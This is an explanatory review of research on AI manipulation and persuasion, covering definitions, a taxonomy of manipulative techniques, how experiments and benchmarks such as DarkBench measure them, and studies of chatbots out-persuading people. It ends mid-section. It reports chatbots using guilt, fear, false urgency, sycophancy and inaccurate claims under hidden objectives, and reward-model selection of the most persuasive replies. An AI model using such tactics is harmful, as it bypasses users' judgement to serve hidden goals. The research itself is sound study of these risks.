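# AI manipulation: which techniques work, which do harm, and how people respond

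## What is AI manipulation, and how do researchers measure it?

AI manipulation occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what a person believes, chooses or does by getting around or weakening their ability to reason about it. Researchers mostly study chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by processing huge collections of it. People ask these chatbots about politics, money and health, and whoever runs a chatbot can give it a goal, such as selling a product or winning a vote, without telling the user.

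Concern about manipulation by computer predates chatbots and rose sharply after 2016, when the firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of profiling voters in several countries and aiming advertisements at their psychological weak points. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes how a conversation differs from an advertisement. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply. Over a long series of conversations it can influence someone in steps too small to notice, and nobody reviews the vast number of exchanges.

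### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Suppose Nadia has £5,000 in a bank account and asks a chatbot whether to move it into an investment fund. The company behind the chatbot earns a fee if she invests, and has instructed the chatbot to recommend the fund. Nadia doesn't know about the instruction, so the chatbot has a hidden objective.

Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, so everything the chatbot writes to Nadia in favour of the fund counts. (Some philosophers reserve the word for appeals to reason, which causes much confusion in this literature.) Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that she can understand, inspect and reject, such as the fund's fees, its average return, its worst year, and what inflation does to cash in a bank. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that overwhelming someone with technical terms they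 cannot understand only looks like rational persuasion. Rational persuasion can also involve emotion, since Nadia's dread of losing a house deposit is a legitimate consideration.

Manipulation gets around a person's judgement or weakens it. A chatbot urging a woman to invest in a fund might write that a caring mother would not let her children's money sit idle. That remark can manipulate her without stating anything false. Deception is one form of manipulation and means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance by claiming that the fund has never had a losing year when it once fell by a fifth.

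Coercion changes a person's options. If a bank froze a customer's account until she bought a fund, buying it would be her only sensible choice, and she would know that the bank had forced her into it. Nudging means arranging a choice so that people are more likely to pick one option but remain free to pick another. An app that shows the box for "invest £50 a month" already ticked is a nudge, and default enrolment in retirement saving is the textbook example.

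Scholars disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a mental bias or corrects one. On their view, a nutrition label does not manipulate, but a cafeteria that puts salads at eye level plausibly does. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to be at eye level, just as some option has to come first on Nadia's screen. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) responds by comparing this to a crowded train, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another but still may not shove a rival out of the door.

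Real conversations mix these forms. One reply to Nadia could state the fees correctly and then play on her guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The target doesn't notice the influence and could not easily discover it by thinking about why they made the decision. This definition fits the common experience of feeling played after learning the truth. It also clearly separates manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, which both happen openly.

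Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In his 1996 account, beliefs should be true, attention should be on what matters to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) describes it as careless influence, meaning that the manipulator picks a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the other person any reason to act. "Careless" suggested laziness, but many manipulators plan with great care, so Klenk switched to "indifference" in a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*.

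The accounts disagree about whether an open guilt trip is manipulation. Suppose the chatbot tells Nadia that it has spent an hour on her question and would be disappointed if she left the money where it is. She sees that the message is meant to pressure her into moving it. Susser and colleagues would say that the chatbot has not succeeded in manipulating her, because once she knows about the pressure she can weigh it like any other fact. They suspect that most open guilt trips were meant to be covert. Noggle's 1996 account counts the message as manipulation if the guilt is misplaced, and it is hard to see what Nadia could owe a piece of software. Klenk's account also counts it as manipulation, because the chatbot's disappointment has no bearing on where she should keep her savings.

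Nagging is harder for Noggle's theory to explain. If the chatbot just asks again every day until Nadia gives in for the sake of peace, she may hold no false belief and feel no misplaced emotion. His revised theory of 2025 treats giving in as a different sort of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement, though critics doubt that all pressure works that way.

These differences matter for protecting people as well as for theory. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling Nadia about the hidden objective and the tactics would end it, but if indifference to reasons is enough, the chatbot could go on manipulating her even after she knew about them.

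AI raises a further problem for definitions that require intent, because it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a screen and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent. It could settle on tricks that people would call manipulative if a human salesman used them. One response is to drop the requirement of intent. Others keep it and call the influence "manipulation-like", or blame designers who took too little care. Klenk's account probably handles the case best, because a system that selects messages purely by their results does so without regard to reasons.

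Applied researchers mostly proceed without settling the dispute. Anne Barnhill, a philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia, argues that identifying the specific feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem often matters more than agreeing on a definition. Researchers who list manipulation techniques take roughly this approach.

### The techniques

El-Sayed and colleagues compiled the most useful list of AI manipulation techniques, drawing on a literature review and workshops with academics in several disciplines. The list sorts the techniques into six groups and ranks the groups by how likely each is to damage a person's ability to make their own decisions.

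| Group | What it includes | Risk of damage to the person's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable falsehoods, fake expertise, posing as a human, realistic synthetic images or voices without a label | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Stirring up fear or guilt, pressure to conform, making people doubt their own perception, scapegoating, threats, empty promises | Higher |
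| Anthropomorphism | Human names, talk of "I" and "me", simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring the user, agreeing whatever the facts | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, a first figure that pulls later estimates towards it, a poor option that makes another look good, selective facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details about the user, adapting to views, mood or personality | Lower |

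Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting an argument to a listener can be part of reasoning with her. Nadia, for example, is better served by an answer about house deposits than by one about pensions. Personalisation is dangerous when combined with other techniques, since a chatbot with information that she is anxious can use it to choose a frightening message that may work on her. Rapport can also serve good or bad ends, because people listen more readily to a source they like, whether it offers sound reasons or tricks. A chatbot that projects warmth also gives the impression that it has feelings, which El-Sayed and colleagues believe it cannot have.

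El-Sayed and colleagues based the ranking on argument, and they call it no exact science and invite others to contest it. It covers only the risk to judgement, so a highly ranked technique is not necessarily effective. Much of the evidence behind the list comes from robots or from people influencing each other. Some of the boundaries also look debatable. For example, cherry-picking true facts about the fund falls under the choice environment, a step below deception, but it could leave Nadia just as wrong about what she is buying.

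### Two harms and two measures

The damage to Nadia's judgement is process harm, the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a manipulated belief or action turns out badly for the person. Either can occur alone. If the chatbot used guilt to make her pay off an expensive debt, she might be better off, but the manipulation would still be a process harm. Honest persuasion can also lead to bad outcomes. A chatbot could give her sound reasons for buying the fund shortly before the market fell. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who takes good advice about diet and develops an eating disorder.

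Many philosophers, though not all, accept that manipulation is wrong to some degree even when a greater good outweighs it. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, so the wrong has little to do with autonomy. The usual reply is that false information leaves a person less able to reach the goals she has chosen, even though she made the choice herself. Shlomo Cohen wrote in 2025 that manipulation is "not even typically bad", given how much small manipulations smooth everyday dealings. European law prohibits manipulative AI techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

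Each harm has a measurable stand-in. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use propensity for process harm and efficacy for outcome harm. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, meaning recognisable tactics in a message. They look for eight of them:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- sowing doubt about the person's surroundings
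- sowing doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The propensity score is the share of replies that contain at least one manipulative cue. A language model identifies these replies, after researchers check its judgements against those of human annotators.

Efficacy is how much an interaction changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. It is a rather loose proxy for harmful manipulation. Moving savings from one fund to another, for example, does no damage in itself, and people may do it for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive efficacy" because their measure includes the effect of honest arguments as well as manipulative cues.

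Propensity and efficacy need not rise together, and two theories from psychology help explain why. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over a lifetime what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this "persuasion knowledge" to cope with new attempts. Once Nadia recognises "offer ends tonight" as a sales trick, she learns something about the seller from it and less about the fund. Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose want to restore it, and that the threatened option can become more attractive to them. A heavy-handed chatbot might therefore leave Nadia more attached to her bank account. Neither theory predicts that tactics always fail, because a person has to notice the tactic or feel the pressure before they resist.

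### The standard experiment

Researchers need human participants to measure efficacy. The usual design has six steps, which can be illustrated with the investment task that Akbulut and colleagues used in some of their nine experiments at Google DeepMind. Participants recruited through online crowd-work platforms believed they were trying out an AI investment service.

1. Participants give a first rating, typically by placing themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. In the investment task they divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. Without this step a researcher could not distinguish people whom the chatbot moved from people who agreed with it already.
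2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a conversation or to a control text. With enough people, chance spreads the cautious and the gullible evenly across the groups, so a later difference between groups points to the treatment.
3. Participants in the conversation groups exchange at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot that has a hidden objective, here to promote one of the funds. For one group its instructions call for manipulative cues. For another they give only the goal and forbid invented facts and deception. The control group turns over cards with three arguments for the favoured fund and three against its rival.
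4. Everyone gives a second rating.
5. Participants face a choice with money at stake. They can keep a bonus of $1 or put some of it into the strategy they have just chosen, on the understanding that a replay of past markets may double it, leave it unchanged or halve it. Agreeing with a chatbot costs nothing, so this step tests whether the new opinion carries over into action.
6. A debriefing, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, reveals the set-up. The funds were fictional and no investment took place.

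The result depends heavily on what the control group reads. Because the cards are as one-sided as the chatbot, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided text. The same chatbot would probably have looked more powerful if the control group had read nothing. Persuasive cards can also make a chatbot look weak, which Akbulut and colleagues suspect happened in their health task.

### How to read the results

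The simplest measure is the belief shift, the change in a person's rating from before to after the conversation. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 has shifted by 15 points. Researchers average the shifts in each group and subtract the control group's average from the chatbot group's.

Scales differ between studies, so many papers convert the result into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores scatter around their average. Suppose the chatbot group shifts by 12 points, the control group shifts by 7, and the standard deviation is 25. The effect is then (12 − 7) / 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. The same 5-point difference would give a larger effect in a sample of like-minded people, because their scores scatter less.

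Yes-or-no outcomes, such as changing sides or staking the bonus, call for a different measure. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people to whom it happened divided by the number to whom it did not. In another invented example, 40 of 100 people change sides after a chat, and 25 of 100 do so after reading a card:

- odds after the chat: 40 / 60 = 0.67
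- odds after the card: 25 / 75 = 0.33
- odds ratio: 0.67 / 0.33 = 2.0

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chat made no difference compared with the card. Here the ratio is 2.0, and the share of people who changed sides rose from 25% to 40%. That is 15 more people in every hundred, or 1.6 times as many, not twice as many. The size of this increase depends heavily on the starting share. If only 2% had changed sides after the card, the same odds ratio would imply about 4% after the chat. With groups of this size, the estimate is also rough. Its 95% confidence interval, the usual margin for chance, runs from about 1.1 to 3.7.

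Counting the people who change sides ignores how far each person moved. Akbulut and colleagues record a "flip" when a participant crosses the midpoint of 50 in the direction that the chatbot or the cards favour. A move from 48 to 52 therefore counts as a flip, but a much larger move from 10 to 45 does not.

### What such experiments cannot show

Researchers can't ethically run the most important test, which is whether a chatbot would talk people out of their real savings, because it could seriously harm participants. Experiments use a dollar of bonus money and an invented fund instead. It is unknown whether this overstates or understates how well manipulation works outside the study. People may guard their own £5,000 more carefully than a study bonus, but a skilled manipulator with weeks to work may also get further than one with five rounds of messages.

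Participants are also less free to leave than Nadia, who could close the window after the first pushy reply. They are paid for finishing and must complete a minimum number of exchanges. In the policy version of the task, they could not leave the browser window. This rule protected the cover story, which involved invented charities, but it also kept people from looking anything up or asking a friend.

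A shift also doesn't show what caused it. If Nadia moves her money after a chat that contained both a fee comparison and a guilt trip, either could be the reason. Comparing a chatbot told to manipulate with one given only a goal helps a little, because participants are randomly assigned to one or the other. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single cue, since the chatbot varies its cues with the conversation. A stubborn participant may draw more appeals to fear, for example, which would make those appeals seem ineffective.

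### Tests without people

Experiments on people are slow and costly, and many researchers use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested chatbots for dark patterns, designs or conversational habits that steer users towards what the provider wants and against their own interest. Their 660 prompts cover six categories:

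- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, such as posing as the user's friend
- sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user
- anthropomorphism
- harmful generation, a willingness to produce dangerous or misleading material
- sneaking, which means altering the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

The team gave each prompt once to 14 models and had three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judge all 9,240 answers, including their own. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of the answers on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Individual models averaged from 30% to 61%.

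Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so 48% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter it. The average also includes harmful generation, which often means complying with a user's harmful request and has little to do with manipulating that user. At least one of the three judges may have been biased towards its own model family, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two did. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

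A benchmark of this kind measures only propensity, because no user reads the answers or could be influenced by them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. Some newer benchmarks use a second language model to play the user over several turns, but the result then depends on how realistically that model imitates a person. When Akbulut and colleagues ran their own chatbot with simulated participants, it used manipulative cues more often than with real ones, so simulating users can distort even a propensity score.

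## Which techniques change minds most in conversation?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of persuasion techniques so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues in areas such as housing, immigration and defence, and each model had instructions to persuade the person to take a particular position. The researchers measured the effect on the usual 100-point scale, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

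Opinion moved by 9.4 points on average across the settings. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its information about the person, so they could estimate how much each added to the shift.

| What changed | Comparison | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation against a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
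| The developer's later training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training to persuade, by imitation | Open models with and without it | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Training to persuade, by choosing the best reply | Open models with and without it | 2.3 |
| The same method on commercial models | With and without it | 0.6 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
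| Personalisation | With and without data about the person | 0.4 |

### Training and instructions

Bigger models were more persuasive, but the advantage was modest and hard to see among commercial models. Companies train their models further after the initial phase, each in its own undisclosed way, and this seems to matter more than size. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the table are probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

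They also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations barely made it more persuasive. Adding a second model, called a reward model, worked better. It had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader with a modest budget could bypass the commercial models and whatever safeguards come with them.

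The researchers randomly assigned eight versions of the instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out someone's views at length before arguing, also did worse. Deep canvassing has worked well in door-to-door campaigns, so its poor result here may be due more to the short typed chats than to the technique.

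### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. About 81% scored above 50, which counted as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share:

- With the instruction to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, against 78% with other instructions.
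- For GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments, the same instruction cut the share from 70% to 56%.
- The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.
- Choosing replies with the reward model cost open models 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the settings. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. They averaged 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, which is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, which is about one.

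False claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, since a model that has to produce 20 or more in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, and settings with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness also isn't universal, as training by imitation made the open models about 5 percentage points more accurate without changing how persuasive they were.

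The automated accuracy scores deserve some caution. Two professional fact-checkers largely agreed with them on 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84), but all of those messages came from the older GPT-4o. Nobody ran the same check on the newer models that produced the densest and least accurate conversations.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other, then measured how their opinions and voting intentions changed, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

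More than 2,000 Americans took part in an experiment with political chatbots before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him, the news website Brewminate reports. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland during the 2025 elections. They were larger still on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before, while few are likely to have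 had a settled view on psychedelics.

According to the same article, the effects were lasting, and persuasion fell by more than half when the researchers barred the chatbots from using facts and evidence. The chatbots' claims were not always accurate, and according to AIhub's account, even accurate claims can mislead by omission. For example, a chatbot could list only a candidate's successes.

AEI puts the American result at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is shaky because the advertisements were tested in other experiments with other participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a more direct comparison by randomly assigning Americans to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support for letting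 illegal immigrants qualify for lower in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. However, a conversation takes several minutes longer than a video, and people were paid to sit through either one.

### AI against champion debaters and fundraisers

A skilled person is harder for AI to out-persuade than an advertisement, because a person can respond to what someone says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangers, compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

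The human side included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 persuaders had qualified through a four-round tournament of 1,154 crowd workers. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

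| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads come from slightly different statistical models, so small gaps between rows mean little. AI was clearly ahead of every group, and no individual human beat its average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

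For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, review their own old conversations and see what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their gain of one point could easily be due to chance.

The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, whereas the AI otherwise produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

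In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21 pence. Its instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Among people given another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversations, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than those who had talked to a canvasser. Much of the fading seems to happen early, as only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's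 effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments.

The contest's format also favored the AI. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, and a canvasser's skills may depend partly on voice and presence. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept them from using AI, but also slowed them down when speed was already their main disadvantage.

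### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the two were about equally persuasive. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied widely between studies.

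The comparisons included in the average explain much of its conflict with the 2026 contest. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message, although AI does best in conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed five factors together, conversations favoured AI more than single messages did, but 12 comparisons are too few to support such an analysis.

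Two of the comparisons, which include almost half of all the participants, come from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and three co-authors. It found a chatbot no more persuasive than a short campaign video. In one of its experiments, the chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, typically wrote 281 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote more than that in a single message. When Chen and colleagues later tested newer models, the chatbots typically wrote between 600 and 760 words and were more persuasive than the videos.

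Newer models and longer conversations came in together, so we can't tell from these studies which mattered more. In the experiment with the slowed-down AI, a 2026 model lost its lead when it had to write like a person, which suggests that length and speed explain much of the difference. Either way, the meta-analysis summarizes the early research fairly but is a poor guide to current chatbots.

### Does it help to know the person?

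Researchers disagree more about personalisation than about any other technique. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than messages that were not personalised. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age and education. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the pairs where one side did better (an odds ratio of 1.8, with a margin from about 1.3 to 2.6). But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added only 0.4 points, and no version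 of it added more than one.

Part of the conflict comes from what each study compared. The headline result from Salvi and colleagues compares an AI that had personal data with a human, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of being an AI. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also reported GPT-4's lead without personal data, which was smaller and could have been chance. These results don't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the difference between the two leads could also be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation directly by comparing AI conversations with and without personal data.

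A chatbot learns about people by talking to them. If Nadia mentions that she is saving for a house deposit, the chatbot can use that whether or not it started with a file on her. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured the value of having the information in advance, which is likely to be smaller in a conversation than in a one-off message. They used mostly opinions and demographics, whereas Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological traits.

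Studies also define success differently. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) lists the work by Matz and colleagues among studies in which people perceived tailored content as more persuasive, but a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. In experiments on charitable giving described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave.

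The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the comparison message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, donation appeals tailored to the reader did better than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to a different type of person consistently did worse than both. An experiment that compared well-matched appeals with badly matched ones would therefore exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

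The two sides disagree less than it appears. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended an earlier experiment in which tailoring political messages to people's demographics made no difference. They agreed with their critics that this did not prove personalisation useless, and they expected later experiments to find advantages. The best current estimate is that personalisation gives a small but real gain in political conversation. That estimate comes from short conversations and one type of data, and the gain could be larger for a chatbot with months of information about someone's worries.

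### Do facts do the persuading?

On the evidence so far, making factual claims seems to be the most powerful technique. In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led to more factual claims also led to larger shifts in opinion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. In the 2026 contest, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of conversations. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any separate advantage for AI.

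But in 2025 the researchers randomly assigned only the instructions, and counted the claims afterwards. An instruction to use facts probably changes other things too, such as the length of the messages and how expert they sound, and any of these could be what persuades people. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, but its margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99, almost the full range from no relationship to a perfect one.

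Slowing the AI down came closer to a real test, because participants were randomly assigned to the slow version. The slow AI made two thirds fewer claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive. Participants also rated its arguments as much weaker and said they learned much less, while their enjoyment fell only about half as much. That pattern fits the idea that information matters most. However, the slow AI also wrote shorter messages and took longer to write them, and either change could have made it less persuasive. A statistical comparison suggested that the number of claims mattered more than the number of words, but this again relies on counts made afterwards.

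When Lin and colleagues removed facts from some of their conversations, persuasion fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. A chatbot that cannot answer "where did you get that?" will look evasive, and people may find it less persuasive for that reason.

Chen and colleagues have also produced the strongest evidence against the idea. In two experiments with 19,145 participants in all, they gave chatbots either a plain instruction to persuade or one to rely on information. In the first experiment, the information instruction, copied word for word from the 2025 experiments, gave no overall advantage. In the second, it helped Claude and Grok somewhat but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 percentage points to 11. The instruction did lead chatbots to present more evidence, so more evidence does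 not always persuade more people. The experiments covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, and Americans may already have heard most of the arguments on both.

To see what worked instead, they had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion styles. Using sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest shifts. Rebutting the person's views, and to a lesser degree hedging, was associated with smaller shifts. These are correlations, and the cause could easily run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already sounds convinced.

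Facts also seem less important when the goal is action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot made people more likely to sign real petitions, in a sample of 14,779 British adults. Conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another, which compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined all the approaches. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

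The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects. But they had only 15 settings in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Facts may still move people to act, since the AI that raised more money than the canvassers relied on facts about what a donation would do.

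Facts thus probably cause much of AI's power to change opinions, but this isn't proven. None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment, which would randomly assign the number of claims while keeping the length, speed and tone of the messages the same.

### Is a flood of claims still rational persuasion?

Rational persuasion has to leave people able to examine the reasons they are given. An AI that makes 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation presents a new one roughly every 23 seconds, including the time the person spends typing. If a chatbot sent Nadia 37 claims about fund fees, tax and inflation, she could question any of them but look into at most a few before the conversation moved on. In the 2026 contest, the system ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes, which left little time to check anything.

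This is arguably still rational persuasion. The claims are in writing and relevant to the issue, and most of those in the 2025 experiments were accurate. People rarely verify what a newspaper or a doctor tells them, and few would call that manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that effects lasting months are hard to explain if people were clicking through without thinking.

Their data on accuracy, however, suggest that people were not weighing the evidence well, since that should have made true claims more persuasive than false ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with a feeling of having learned a lot. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

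Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters, but they cannot tell them apart with their data. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person cares about. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases people are responding to reasons, even if some of the reasons are false. A chatbot that relied on the third would be using quantity to get around people's judgement, much as El-Sayed and colleagues describe with technical jargon.

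Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's indifference to reasons, so whether a chatbot manipulates depends more on how it picks its claims than on the listener. The reward model in the 2025 experiments scored replies only by how much they were likely to change someone's mind. By his definition, a chatbot that chooses its words this way would count as manipulative even if everything it wrote were true.

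## Do fear, guilt, false urgency and other pressure tactics work?

A chatbot with a goal and plenty of facts can already change many people's minds, and so far pressure tactics seem to add little. In two randomised studies, chatbots told to use psychological tactics mostly did about as well as chatbots that had a hidden objective and chose their own methods. Neither study can rule out a modest benefit, and neither tested every tactic fairly.

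### Adding tactics to a goal

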